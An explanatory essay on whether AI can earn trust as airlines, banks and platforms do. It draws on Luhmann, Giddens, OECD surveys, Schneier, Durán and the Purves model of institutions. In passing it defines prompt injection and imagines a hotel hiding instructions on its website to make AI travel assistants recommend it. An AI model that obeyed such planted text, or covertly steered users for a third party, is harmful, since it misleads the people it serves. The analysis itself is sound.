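# Whether AI can be trusted on the same terms as institutions and platforms: reliability, predictability and their limits

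## How people come to trust institutions and platforms

Trust is a willingness to depend on someone or something that one cannot fully check. Sociologists, philosophers and management scholars have long studied trust, mostly in people and organisations, and artificial intelligence (AI) now gives them a new case. People take medical advice from AI systems, have them write software and leave them to carry out tasks alone. Airlines, banks and ride-hailing platforms earned public trust even though hardly any customers know their employees' motives. Whether AI systems could earn trust in the same way depends on how those organisations earned it.

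Social trust is the confidence that strangers, organisations or systems will behave reliably and predictably, without any knowledge of their motives. A passenger extends it to an airline when she boards a plane without knowing the pilot, whether the engines are well maintained, or why the air traffic controller came to work. If the pilot were her sister, she might also feel interpersonal trust, which is based on knowledge of a person's character and intentions. The security writer Bruce Schneier has built an argument about AI on the contrast between these two kinds of trust. Reliance means acting on the expectation that something will work, with no view of its motives or obligations. The passenger relies in this way on her seat belt, which has no motives or obligations.

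Philosophers often distinguish trust from reliance by how people feel after a failure. *Trust and Trust-Engineering in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Chen, 2021) describes this test but disputes the sceptical conclusions that others draw from it about AI. Misplaced reliance leads to disappointment, while misplaced trust leads to resentment and a sense of betrayal. If a computer loses an important document, its owner is disappointed, but it would sound odd to say that the computer had betrayed him. The difference in feeling reflects two kinds of expectation. People can expect *that* something will happen, as they do with the weather, or they can expect it *of* somebody, who is then answerable for it.

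The airline is an awkward case for this test. A passenger whose flight never leaves will not feel as she would if her sister had lied to her. But she will complain, ask for a refund and perhaps write to the regulator, because the airline, unlike the weather, owed her something. So social trust can exist without motives, but in practice it seldom exists without obligations. Social trust can also be misplaced. Every depositor may trust a fraudulent bank until the week it collapses, which is why we need to distinguish trustworthiness (deserving trust) from being trusted.

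### Confidence, expert systems and institutions

In *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust*, the sociologist Niklas Luhmann (2000) argues that ordinary talk about trust confuses it with confidence. A confident person does not consider alternatives, as when most people leave the house every morning without a weapon and without thinking about whether to carry one. Trust requires a choice and a risk, as when a buyer picks a used car that may turn out to be a dud, or parents leave a babysitter alone in the flat when they could have stayed at home. After a bad outcome, the confident person blames something outside, while the person who trusted has to regret a decision. Luhmann adds that trust is involved only when the possible damage exceeds the advantage, since otherwise a simple calculation would be enough to decide.

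People can have either trust or confidence in the same thing. Elections partly turn confidence in politicians into trust, because voters choose, and a spreading belief that votes change nothing turns that trust back into confidence. The same distinction applies to AI. Someone who picks one chatbot from several is trusting it, in Luhmann's sense, while a loan applicant whose bank runs her application through a model made no such choice and needs confidence in the system.

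In this vocabulary, most of what passengers feel towards aviation is confidence, and some writers would not call it trust at all. An essay in *The Hedgehog Review* (2001) limits trust to situations where people cannot predict what others will do. By contrast, the British sociologist Anthony Giddens, in *The Consequences of Modernity* (1990), objected that people rarely consider alternatives in the way Luhmann requires, and he treated trust as a continuous state and a particular type of confidence. The disagreement is partly about words, but it affects whether predictability can earn trust. If people need trust only where they cannot predict, making a system more predictable removes the need for trust rather than earning it. The term "social trust" fits Giddens's usage.

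Giddens called the object of such trust an expert system, meaning a body of technical or professional knowledge that organises part of the world people live in. The term is unrelated to the computer programs of the same name. A man who walks upstairs in his own house depends on architects' and builders' knowledge that he lacks. When he drives to the airport, he depends on the designers of cars, junctions and traffic lights, and when he boards a plane, he depends on systems he knows even less about. Giddens argued that the man's faith is less in the particular people than in the knowledge they apply. Such trust involves some ignorance by definition, since nobody would need to trust a system they wholly understood.

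People have some grounds for this faith, since they learn from experience that such systems generally work as they should. Regulators license machines and oversee the standards of aircraft manufacturers, and airlines publish their deaths per passenger mile. Other sources of trust have much less to do with whether the plane is safe. Giddens suggested that schooling gives children a general respect for technical knowledge long before they learn how often experts disagree. People also meet representatives of expert systems, such as doctors, judges and cabin crew, at what he called access points. He thought that the crew's studied calm probably reassures passengers as much as any number of safety statistics. Experts also hide a good deal from the public, and patients would be unlikely to trust a hospital so completely if they knew of every mistake on its wards. Access points can produce trust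 whether or not the system deserves it, because a steward's cheerfulness doesn't show whether the engines are sound.

When people have good grounds for trust, someone has usually put those grounds in place. The *Call for Submissions* (2022) for an issue of Organization Studies on trust notes that trust matters most under high uncertainty, which is also when people find it hardest to predict whether the other party is trustworthy. Institution-based trust is one way to deal with this difficulty. The idea goes back to the sociologist Lynne Zucker, whose *Production of Trust* (1985) traced the institutional sources of economic structure between 1840 and 1920. For example, a passenger does not need to assess the pilot, because a licence, training and an employer's procedures have narrowed down what the pilot is likely to do. *Mediated trust* (Bodó, 2021) draws on Zucker to explain how this works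 among strangers. Professional associations, firms, newspapers and churches give people common knowledge and rules, which re-create on a large scale some of the familiarity that neighbours have with one another.

Bodó also draws on the sociologists Susan Shapiro and Piotr Sztompka, who observed that modern societies produce trust largely by organising distrust. Auditors, inspectors, courts, backup systems and insurers all exist because an organisation might fail or cheat. They discourage, detect and punish breaches, and compensate for them, so a customer who knows they exist can deal with a company she knows nothing else about.

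This account has two difficulties. First, as Möllering points out in *Understanding Trust from the Perspective of Sociological Neoinstitutionalism* (2005), institutions that support trust become objects of trust themselves once people start to rely on them. A passenger who trusts a pilot because of the licence must also trust the body that issued it. Second, institutions may get too much credit for producing trust. The sociologist Mark Granovetter argued that the trust on which business runs comes far more from personal relations than from contracts or authority structures. Susan Shapiro, in *The Social Control of Impersonal Trust* (1987), complained that he never defined trust, which makes his claim hard to test. His claim is also least plausible for airlines and apps, whose customers have no personal relations with them.

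### What people judge organisations by

The best-known criteria for trustworthiness come from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party and names three qualities that make that party trustworthy. Ability is competence in a specific domain, so a bank that is good at safeguarding deposits may be poor at giving investment advice. Benevolence is the extent to which the trustee seems to want to do good to the person who trusts it. Integrity means keeping to principles that person finds acceptable.

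A field study gives the list some support. In *The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management*, Mayer and Davis (1999) studied employees' trust in top management at one organisation over 14 months. During that time it introduced a performance appraisal system that employees found more acceptable. Trust in top management rose, and employees' views of their managers' ability, benevolence and integrity accounted for the link between the new system and the added trust. The study was a quasi-experiment, without random assignment to rule out other causes. Still, a change of procedure altered what employees thought of their managers, which is roughly what the theory of institution-based trust would predict.

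Reliability is only one part of trust in two rival models. The three-factor model does not list it separately, but it can fit partly under ability and partly under integrity, since keeping promises takes both. *Organizational Trust* presents a model with five dimensions: reliability, competence, openness and honesty, concern for employees, and identification with the organisation.

The largest body of evidence on trust in public institutions comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose members are mostly wealthy democracies. OECD's *Drivers of trust over time* (2026) defines trust as a belief that a person or institution will act consistently with one's expectation of positive behaviour. Because the expected behaviour must be positive, predictability alone is not enough. An office whose clerks always demand a bribe is predictable,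 but nobody would say they trusted it. The framework accordingly has five drivers, two about competence (reliability and responsiveness) and three about values (integrity, openness and fairness).

The latest survey covered 33 member countries, mostly in the autumn of 2025, and asked people to rate their trust on a scale from 0 to 10. On average, 40% gave their national government a 6 or more, and 43% gave it a 4 or less. Trust was much higher in the armed forces (66%), the police (63%) and the courts (54%), and slightly higher in local government (46%) and the civil service (45%). The United States did not take part, but the Partnership for Public Service, in *How trust in the U.S. government compares with democracies*, asked Americans an identical question and found that 27% trusted the federal government.

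Good everyday public services go with only slightly higher trust in the national government. OECD's *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026) records that 68% of recent users were satisfied with administrative services such as getting a passport, 28 percentage points above the share of people who trust the national government. Trust is linked far more strongly to whether people think the government uses the best available evidence in large decisions and balances the interests of present and future generations. It is also 47 points higher among people who feel that the political system gives them a say than among people who do not.

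Reliability still matters. The OECD counts readiness for emergencies and support during an economic crisis as forms of it, and changes in how people saw reliability and responsiveness in large decisions explained slightly more of the recent movement in trust than changes in their views of fairness, integrity and openness. Daily service also matters much more for trust in the civil service and local government. People seem to judge an institution by what they think it is for, and an efficient passport office is weak evidence of how a cabinet will handle a war.

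These are all associations, and some of the influence may run the other way. People who already dislike a government will be inclined to think it ignores evidence, although the analysis adjusted for whether respondents had voted for the party in power. The survey also measures perceptions, which, as the OECD acknowledges, complement measures of actual performance but do not replace them. Trust can take many years to reflect a good record, and may be about as slow to reflect a bad one. In Greece, trust in government fell to 7% in 2012, at the bottom of the economic crisis, and has since recovered much less steadily than the country's public finances and services.

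Respondents judged their governments' use of AI by the same mix of criteria. According to the OECD, more than four in ten believed AI could help governments improve services or cut costs. Fewer were confident that governments would ensure fairness, transparency, privacy and human oversight.

### Ratings, service commitments and audits

A ride-hailing platform must persuade riders to trust both the platform itself and a driver they have never met. Bodó calls such services trust mediators because they now provide much of the assurance that people used to get from reputation and local institutions.

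Ratings are the most visible tool ride-hailing platforms use to build trust. Each rider scores the driver, the platform publishes the average, and drivers with low averages risk losing their place. That threat makes the scores valuable but also distorts them. A rider who knows that three stars could put a driver out of work has a reason to give five for a mediocre trip. When enough riders do this, the averages cluster near the top, and a 4.8 that looks excellent may be lower than most drivers' scores. Ratings also reflect only what riders can notice, such as the driver's manners and the cleanliness of the car, and not the condition of the brakes.

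Businesses that buy computing services tend to want a firmer assurance, and they get it from a service-level agreement, a contract in which the provider commits to a measurable standard and accepts a penalty for missing it. If a provider promises that a service will be available 99.9% of the time, then in a 30-day month (43,200 minutes) it may be down for about 43 minutes before the provider owes its customers anything. The penalty is commonly a credit on the bill, which may be far less than the outage cost the customer. The agreement also covers only what the parties thought to measure, so a service can be available all month and still give wrong answers without breaching an availability target.

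The remaining tool is the audit, an independent check of an organisation's claims, systems and practices against a standard. EU law now requires the largest online platforms to undergo one every year. Bodó wrote before that law existed. He argued that banks and airlines developed under the oversight of regulators, courts and insurers, whereas digital platforms spread faster than similar oversight could develop, and some deliberately resisted it. He concluded that it is at best impossible to establish whether these platforms are trustworthy, and that at worst people have no reason to trust them. His argument is theoretical and includes no measurements, and his conclusion is probably too strong for a platform with audited accounts and a long public record. But he does identify what a platform can lack even when users trust it, which is oversight by outside bodies.

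When people say they trust an airline because it is reliable, they are relying on much more than its record of safe flights. Their trust also depends on the rules that pilots must follow, the penalties for breaking them, the inspectors who do not work for the airline, and some belief that those in charge care whether passengers live. These also reinforce one another. The record is as good as it is partly because of the inspectors, and the public can believe the record because the airline is not the only one keeping it.

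### Reliability, predictability and AI systems

Engineers define reliability more narrowly than people do in everyday speech, as the probability R(t) that an item performs a required function under given conditions for a stated time t. Chen takes this definition from the engineer Alessandro Birolini. A reliability figure is incomplete unless it specifies the function, the conditions and the time. Suppose a pump has a 0.999 probability of getting through any given hour, and failures in different hours are independent. Its chance of running for 1,000 hours without a failure is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. The pump would suit an afternoon's work but not a job that must run for six weeks without maintenance.

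Predictability is distinct from reliability. It is how well an observer, or the system itself, can tell in advance when the system will succeed or fail. A bus that breaks down whenever the temperature falls below zero is unreliable in winter, but its passengers can check the thermometer and take the train. A bus that fails one day in twenty for no visible reason may break down less often over the year, but nobody can plan around it. Airlines are both reliable and predictable, which makes it easy to forget that a system can be one without the other.

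Reliability and predictability look different in AI systems because of how these systems work. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, takes text and computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its developers first adjust billions of internal numbers until the model predicts very large amounts of existing text well, then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. To write an answer, the software chooses a token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again.

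That choice usually involves chance. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.95 and "Sydney" 0.05. If the software draws at random according to these probabilities, about one user in twenty gets the wrong city from the same model and the same prompt. In a longer answer, a different token early on can also change everything after it. Developers can set the software to always take the most likely token, which removes most of this variation, but they often prefer some randomness because it makes the writing less stilted. For the user, the access point is the text itself. Like the cabin crew, it tends to be fluent and courteous whether the answer is right or wrong.

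An agent is an AI system that acts through tools as well as producing text. The model writes a request, such as to open a web page, query a database or run code. Software carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there, sometimes for hundreds of steps. Somebody may catch a chatbot's false sentence before it does harm, but an agent that makes a mistake may already have deleted a file or paid the wrong account.

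Before releasing an AI system, developers test it, usually on tasks they have chosen, with known answers and fixed tools. After release, users write prompts that no tester thought of, conversations run for hours, companies connect the model to their own databases, and the developer may replace the model with a newer one without changing the product's name. An engineer can list the pressures and temperatures at which a pump's reliability figure holds, but nobody can write a complete list of conditions for an AI system that accepts almost any request in almost any setting.

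## The view that AI is a service to be judged by its record

On this view, people should judge an AI system as they judge a parcel service, by how well it does its job over many uses, and need not ask what it wants or how it works. Supporters can point out that there is little other evidence. Nobody can find a motive by inspecting the billions of numbers in a language model, and philosophers disagree about whether it has one. A developer can easily promise that its product has users' interests at heart. Results are better evidence because outsiders can count them, compare them between products and notice when they get worse.

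Good motives are a poor guide to performance. A devoted friend with a bad memory may book a hotel for the wrong week. A good record also doesn't have to be spotless. If a translation program makes fewer serious mistakes than the translators a company could afford, the company has a good reason to use it. Developers of driverless cars make a similar comparison when they compare their crash rates with those of human drivers.

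### How services earn the trust of strangers

In *AI and Trust*, a talk at Harvard Kennedy School in September 2023, Schneier lists four things that lead people to behave in a trustworthy way: morals, concern for their reputation, laws, and security technologies that constrain what they can do. The list comes from his 2012 book *Liars and Outliers*, but he says he had not appreciated how different the first two are from the last two. Morals and reputation work from person to person and support interpersonal trust. Laws and security technologies compel people to behave well whether or not anyone knows them, so they can support social trust among millions of strangers.

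Schneier's main example is sending a parcel across town. The sender can ask a friend she knows to be reliable or pay the post office, whose staff she has never met. Either will deliver it, but only the service can grow into a global company like FedEx. Similarly, borrowers once needed a personal relationship with a banker, but now that algorithms decide on loans, they have many more lenders to choose from. He admits that rules that work at such a scale must ignore most of a person's circumstances and can build in prejudice.

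He also credits Uber with making taxi driving, once among the most dangerous jobs in the United States, much safer, though he gives no figures. The app tracks both driver and passenger, and both want good ratings. The example fits his division a little awkwardly, because a star rating is a kind of reputation, which he had placed on the interpersonal side. Uber's software turned reputation into something a stranger can look up. A published record does the same, which arguably helps the case for judging AI by its record.

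### Mistaking a service for a friend

Schneier argues that people often make a category error, treating services as friends, because they use the word "trust" for both. Companies encourage the mistake with mascots and chatty social media accounts. He expects AI to make it much more common, because people tend to assume that things are the same inside as they appear on the surface. Until recently, only people could hold a conversation, but now chatbots, which corporations build and control, can too. Schneier regards their human-like manner as a design choice and thinks companies could have made them feel more like search engines.

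There is some evidence that manner affects trust. *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them* found that people trust an AI agent less when it seems cold. This differs slightly from the mistake Schneier describes, since a customer may prefer a friendly bank clerk without thinking of him as a friend. But warmth has no obvious connection with how often an agent gets things right, so people who respond to it are judging by something other than the record. Heavy use is also weak evidence of trust, since an employee may use a chatbot every day because her manager insists on it. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, by Everett, Claessens and colleagues, distinguishes between trustworthiness, trust and trusting behaviour.

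Schneier thinks people could rightly trust an AI system that was a reliable, predictable service working for its users, but he denies that current systems are like that. Online services, he argues, are already "double agents" that seem to work for their users while secretly serving their owners. Search engines put paid links at the top, and shops give better places to sellers who pay. He expects AI companies to do this more successfully, because conversation hides an agenda better than a page of links does, and because a personal assistant will know more about its user than any search engine. *AI and Trust* began as a talk at a security conference, and he repeated the argument in his 2025 revision. Both versions warn that people will often have no choice but to use these systems. He is extrapolating from internet business models, and neither version documents an AI assistant that took a secret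 payment, although the incentive he describes is real.

In 2023 he called this danger hidden exploitation and listed several other ways trust in AI can go wrong. A system may sound more expert than it is, fail at a task its user thought it could do, break the law, or behave differently when someone repeats a request, a problem researchers have since measured in agents. A good record would expose most of these failures, because the user ends up with a wrong answer or an unfinished job. Hidden exploitation is harder to expose because the answer looks good to the user.

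### Integrity

Schneier's 2025 version gives much more space to integrity. In computer security, integrity traditionally means that nobody has tampered with the data, whereas management researchers use the word to mean honest character. Schneier extends the security meaning to the quality and completeness of data and code, from collection to deletion. An undo button protects integrity in a small way, and so does restarting a computer to return it to a known good state. Both accidents and attacks count as breaches. One example of an attack is putting stickers on a road sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. Another is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system will read, and the system follows them as if they came from its user.

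Integrity matters to this view because a system's record reflects the state the system was in at the time. Suppose an AI legal researcher has answered 10,000 questions well, and then somebody corrupts the database it draws on. Those answers are no longer much of a guide to the next one. Schneier writes that if nobody can guarantee that a system hasn't been hacked, people won't trust it, however accurate it is. Taken literally, this conflicts with his prediction that people will trust AI systems that don't deserve it. It makes more sense as a claim that people shouldn't trust a system without that guarantee.

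He doesn't claim to know how to provide the guarantee. Engineers built the internet, a reliable network, out of unreliable parts, and he wonders whether they could also build a system with integrity out of parts that lack it. He thinks the answer isn't obvious. He calls for research on this question, ordinary computer security, and laws that bind the companies controlling AI.

### Trusting a process that nobody can see into

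Schneier also wants people to understand an AI system's training, biases and limits. Supporters of computational reliabilism think a belief can be justified with much less understanding. Their position comes from the philosopher Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it results from a reliable process. In *Grounds for trust* (2019), Durán and Formanek give the example of a man who believes that 2 + 2 = 4 because he has counted, and counting small numbers usually works. They argue that researchers may believe a computer simulation's results on the same grounds, if the simulation yields trustworthy results most of the time.

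Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning. He holds that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that its outputs are true most of the time. By "true" he means adequate for the purpose at hand. The main rival is transparency, which justifies an output by showing how the algorithm arrived at it. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, object that transparency can lead to a regress. Researchers commonly explain an opaque program with a second, simpler program, but that one may also be mistaken or biased, and checking it may require a third.

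Durán uses "reliability" to mean a propensity to produce true outputs across an appropriate range of cases, including cases that have not come up yet, so he doesn't think a good track record is enough. If 1,000 people each predicted ten two-candidate elections by tossing a coin, at least one would probably get all ten right (the chance for each is 1 in 1,024) despite having no ability to predict elections.

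To find out whether an algorithm has the right propensity, Durán looks at what he calls reliability indicators, which are of three types:

- technical performance, such as error rates and tests on new kinds of data
- scientific practice, including how well the algorithm fits established theory and whether people who know the subject helped to design it
- social scrutiny, such as debate, replication and acceptance by the relevant communities.

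He compares them with scientists' reasons for trusting a microscope, which include the laws of optics, the skill of the observer and the judgement of other scientists. Indicators can also give grounds for doubt before anything has gone wrong. Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine whose software faults led to overdoses. Before the first accident, an inspector could have found that its makers had tested the software poorly, that its error messages were cryptic, and that it had no backup to prevent a disaster if the software failed.

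One of Durán's examples is a program that sorted photographs of faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal". In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained it on more than 1,850 identity photos, including about 1,120 of people without convictions. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a program separates two groups. Durán reads this as about 95% of faces classified correctly, but the measure is actually the chance that the program ranks a random "criminal" face above a random "non-criminal" one. When Wu and Zhang retrained the program with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, no better than guessing, which suggested that it had originally found some real difference between the two sets of photos.

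Durán still denies that anyone would be justified in believing the face program's verdicts. What counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, which nobody can see in a face, and developers can raise an accuracy figure by choosing the data and settings carefully. He points out that Ptolemy's model of the heavens also predicted well but was wrong about how the planets move. A defender of track records could reply that the model was good enough for someone who only wanted to know where Mars would be next month. Durán himself says that truth means adequacy for a purpose. So if the face program stayed accurate on new people from other places, his definition would seem to make it reliable, at least for sorting photographs. He doubts that it would stay accurate, and that seems to me the better objection, because good results on one collection of photos are too narrow a record to support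 a claim about criminals in general.

A good record in one place also may not carry over to another. IBM sold Watson for Oncology as a system that could recommend treatments for cancer patients, and it had some success in the United States, although critics reported that IBM had exaggerated its abilities. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched the judgement of local doctors. Durán concludes that an algorithm may be reliable only locally. The doctors may have been wrong rather than Watson, but a hospital in Seoul could not assume that the American record would apply to its own patients.

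"Right most of the time" is also a weak standard when some errors are much worse than others. Durán and Pozzi describe a generally reliable medical system that tells one cancer patient he is healthy. If one patient in 100 has cancer, a program that calls everybody healthy is right 99% of the time but misses every cancer. A useful record therefore has to count each kind of error separately and include how serious it is. Durán and Pozzi also worry that researchers may have only a few indicators of a system's reliability, and that these would influence the verdict too much. They don't know how many would be enough.

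### Six dimensions of trustworthiness

In a 2025 article in the philosophy journal *Topoi*, Carina Newen, Emmanuel Müller and Albert Newen proposed a broader test for people, institutions, machines and AI systems. Carina Newen's doctoral dissertation, *Uncertainty Quantification for Interpretable and Reliable Machine Learning* (2025), sets out the test's six dimensions in detail.

| Dimension | What it covers | Relation to reliability |
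|---|---|---|
| Objective functionality | Whether the system has the properties its job requires, and whether somebody keeps checking them | Reliability itself, with long-term checks |
| Transparency | How familiar the system is, its maker's reputation, independent reports, and whether anyone can explain its results | Goes beyond reliability, but helps people to judge it |
| Uncertainty quantification | How much uncertainty comes from the data, the model, chance, and outside attacks | Closest to predictability |
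| Embodiment | Whether the system has a physical body or is purely virtual | Goes beyond reliability |
| Immediacy behaviours | How responsive the system is, and how far users feel in control | Goes beyond reliability |
| Commitment | Whether the system can recognise what a user needs, is designed to provide it, and carries legal responsibility | Goes beyond reliability by adding an obligation |

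An ordinary car does well on most of these. In Germany it must pass regular inspections, most drivers have a rough idea of how the engine works, warning lamps show when an important part has failed, and insurance covers the damage it causes. The dissertation rates ChatGPT much lower. It writes fluent text and responds well to its users, but its developer keeps changing the model, ordinary users don't see how uncertain an answer is, and nothing commits it to telling the truth. According to AlphaGalileo's *Six Criteria for the Reliability of AI*, a press release about the article, the team sees severe deficits in most dimensions for systems such as ChatGPT and self-driving cars.

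The idea of commitment is probably the most useful addition. People who lose their democratic rights can sue the state rather than a particular official, so Newen and colleagues argue that institutions can have commitments, although philosophers have usually reserved them for humans. They define an objective commitment, which requires no feelings. It depends on what the system can recognise, what its designers built it to do even in difficult circumstances, and who is legally responsible. An airline can have such commitments, and perhaps an AI service could too.

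Embodiment and immediacy are much less convincing. The dissertation includes embodiment because studies suggest that people are more likely to trust something physically present, and one component of immediacy is the *illusion* of control. These may explain why people trust a system, but the framework is supposed to assess whether it deserves trust. A fraudulent investment adviser doesn't become more trustworthy by meeting clients in person. Schneier would even count a chatbot's social responsiveness as a danger, since it encourages people to mistake the service for a friend. The scores are also rough, because Newen and her co-authors gave each feature a 0, 2 or 4 from common knowledge and averaged the results. The profiles are therefore better for spotting gaps than for ranking systems.

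### An AI travel assistant

Suppose a company offers an AI assistant that books flights and hotels. To justify trusting the assistant, a record of its performance would have to specify the job, such as finding the best-value trip that meets the traveller's requirements. It would have to cover the conditions in which people will use the assistant, such as family holidays, cancelled flights and travellers who change their minds. It would also have to distinguish minor errors, such as booking a slightly overpriced hotel, from serious ones, such as booking a ticket in the wrong name. Someone other than the company would have to keep the record, and restart or at least review it whenever the company replaced the model.

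Now suppose the assistant completes 990 out of 1,000 bookings without a mistake. A hotel chain then offers the company a secret commission, and the company sets the assistant to prefer that chain whenever one of its hotels meets the traveller's requirements. This changes the hotel on 200 of the next 1,000 trips. Each of those travellers stays three nights and pays $15 a night more than an equally good hotel would have cost, so they lose $45 each, or $9,000 in total. The assistant has become less reliable at finding the best value, but it still completes 99% of bookings without a mistake, and its ratings hardly move because travellers don't see the hotels it left out.

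A supporter of the record view can reasonably reply that we should keep a better record. A single traveller takes too few trips a year to notice the bias, but an independent tester could run the same searches, compare what was available, and see whether the chain turns up more often than price and quality would explain. If the commission affects a fifth of trips, a random sample of 50 has only about a 1 in 70,000 chance of containing none of them (0.8^50). If it affects 1% of trips, that chance rises to about 60%. The tester must also judge which hotels are equally good, and the company can always dispute that judgment by claiming that its partner offers something better, such as breakfast.

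The commission would matter even if it had not yet changed any recommendations, because it gives the company a reason to favour the chain, which the company could do at any time with a small change to the software. Last year's record is therefore a weaker guide to next year's bookings, and a traveller would need to know about the payment to see why. Disclosure would help a good deal, since someone who knows that an agent earns more from one hotel can allow for it or look elsewhere.

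A hotel could also get the same result without paying the company, by hiding instructions on its website that tell AI assistants to recommend it. The company would then have no commission to disclose, and might learn of the problem only when somebody asked why so many travellers were staying at the same hotel.

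## The view that trust belongs to the organisation behind the system

A traveller cannot run the hundreds of searches that would expose a hidden hotel commission, and few people would say she ought to, any more than she ought to inspect an aircraft's engines before flying. On the view that trust belongs to the organisation, she should assess whoever runs the travel assistant rather than the assistant itself, asking what rules bind them and what happens to them when it goes wrong. Schneier's call for laws that bind the companies controlling AI is consistent with this view. But people who hold it disagree about which organisation they mean. It could be the company that built the model, the business that deployed it, the court or hospital that acts on its output, or the regulator that oversees all of them.

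### An authority that can inspect and punish

Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, give the regulator the central role. They argue that the public can only relate to AI as an institution, by which they mean the wider system of rules for AI and the means of enforcing them. They explicitly exclude the companies that produce or use AI.

Their argument starts from the fact that most people are subject to AI rather than users of it. A customer who distrusts a gadget can choose not to buy it, and if enough customers do the same, the maker has to improve it. A job applicant whose application goes through a screening program has no such choice and may not know the program exists. Her distrust costs the company no money, so it gives the company no reason to improve.

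Other researchers had adapted the ability, benevolence and integrity model to AI. In that model, a person forms a belief about how trustworthy something is, decides to accept the risk, and then acts. Knowles and Richards think this process fails for the public at every stage. People lack the expertise to assess one AI system, let alone all those they encounter in a week, and they cannot learn from experience of systems they never notice. They also don't know the risks, and even if they did, they could seldom do anything about them.

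The public therefore does not need to trust individual AI systems, provided that expert auditors can examine each one and an authority has the power to approve or punish based on their findings.

Knowles and Richards take the three parts of their model from Giddens. Auditors and developers need a shared language, so that a statistic about error rates can count as evidence for or against a legal idea such as fairness. They also need norms, which lose their force if companies break them without consequences. Finally, auditors need real power, with checks on how they use it. Documentation connects these parts, because developers would record how they trained and tested a system and what they intended it for, in a form that auditors can use. Some researchers have compared such documents to nutrition labels on food, but Knowles and Richards doubt that ordinary people could understand them. They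 would also like something similar to case law, a collection of decisions about particular systems that later auditors could cite.

Unlike many researchers, Knowles and Richards think that explaining to the public how AI works could erode trust rather than build it, because it implies that the listener has to do the checking. In their view, somebody must understand the system, and members of the public must be able to challenge it in court, but they should not need any technical knowledge to live unharmed by AI.

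Since the public cannot see most of this, it has to judge by what the institution's representatives do in the open. Publicly admitting that a system was harmful and withdrawing it would build trust, while having many companies certify their own products would damage it. But public conduct can be a display, like the cabin crew's studied calm, and a company may find it cheaper to improve the display than the system. Knowles and Richards reply that trying to earn trust forces an organisation to become more trustworthy. That seems likely when outsiders can check, but much less so otherwise.

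Knowles and Richards have no survey to support their claim that public distrust comes from weak regulation rather than from people's failure to understand AI. Some people also have reasons to distrust the authorities. In *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026) object that certificates and audits serve the outlook of institutions and developers more than that of the people affected. Someone who has experienced surveillance or discrimination may rationally distrust an AI system that complies with every standard. Amugongo and colleagues draw on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which relationships make a person who she is, and want developers to work with communities over long periods. Knowles and Richards could accept much of this, since they too want auditors to use a definition of "trustworthy" that answers public concerns, but it is harder to see what they could offer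 a community that distrusts the regulator itself. They wrote in 2021 that the regulatory system still had to be built, and audit laws have only begun to build it.

### Institutions that make decisions about people

In *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence (Extended Abstract)* (2024), Purves, Sturm and Madock treat an AI system as part of the larger institution that uses it, so the thing to assess includes the court or the bank as well as the software. They think earlier philosophers left a choice between two bad accounts of trustworthy AI, and they want to avoid both. One account holds that only full moral agents can be trustworthy, which makes the phrase "trustworthy AI" nonsense. The other equates trustworthiness with reliability, which would make a good hammer trustworthy.

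They build on an account of institutions in Purves and Davis's *Public Trust, Institutional Legitimacy, and the Use of Algorithms in Criminal Justice*, which adapts the work of the philosopher Karen Jones. Jones holds that a person is trustworthy in some area if she is competent in it and would treat someone's counting on her to do something as a compelling reason to do it. A teacher who marks essays impartially only because she fears getting caught is not fully trustworthy in this sense.

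Institutions may not be able to act for reasons in this sense, so Purves and Davis look at their design instead of their motives. In their account, an institution is responsive to the people who rely on it if someone has successfully designed its procedures and incentives so that its staff act as those people need. Their example of failure is the Rampart scandal in the Los Angeles Police Department, which implicated as many as 70 officers in illegal activity, including stealing cocaine from evidence lockers and selling it. The department's own inquiry found that supervision had been inadequate. Purves and Davis argue that this would have made the department less trustworthy even if no officer had taken advantage of it. A travel company with a secret commission has a similar defect, even if it hasn't yet acted on it.

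Purves and colleagues apply this to AI with three conditions. The system must be competent at its task, respond to the morally relevant facts of the decision, and publicly provide evidence of both.

The condition about evidence is the main difference between Purves and Davis's position and the view that AI should be judged by its record. In 2013 a Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after consulting COMPAS, a program that estimated his risk of reoffending. Its method was a trade secret. Loomis appealed, arguing that this denied him due process, but the state's supreme court upheld the sentence. Purves and Davis think that such secrecy can make a court less trustworthy even when the program is fair and more accurate than people. They also mention a New York prisoner who was refused parole after somebody entered wrong data about him. He could not get access to the program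 to show that the mistake had mattered, and a low average error rate would not address his complaint.

Purves and colleagues limit their model to what they call qualification problems, in which a decision-maker judges whether an individual qualifies for a beneficial or harmful treatment, as in loan and parole decisions. They claim that only AI systems used for such decisions can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. In the extended abstract, they say this follows from reasonable assumptions about trust, but they do not state those assumptions there.

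The most likely reason is the condition about morally relevant facts. If a lender treats two equally good applicants differently because of something that should not count, it wrongs the one it rejects. A lending program can therefore fail people in a way that goes beyond getting the answer wrong. A program that forecasts rain has no such facts to respond to. If the model covered it, only competence and evidence of competence would remain, and the account would reduce trust to reliability, which Purves and colleagues want to avoid. Purves and Davis make a related point about MRI scanners and satellite navigation. Hardly anybody understands how these work, but in many such cases this does not raise the kind of problem that concerns them, because it does not affect anyone's right to fair treatment by a court.

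The limit excludes chatbots that answer medical questions, agents that write software and the assistant that books hotels, which together make up a good part of what people use AI for. It also looks too narrow by its own standard. An assistant that steers a traveller towards a worse deal for the sake of a commission wrongs her, even though nobody was deciding whether she qualified for anything. Purves and colleagues could answer that the company wronged her and the assistant didn't, but they could say the same about the bank and its lending program.

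### Sanctions that reach only the people around the system

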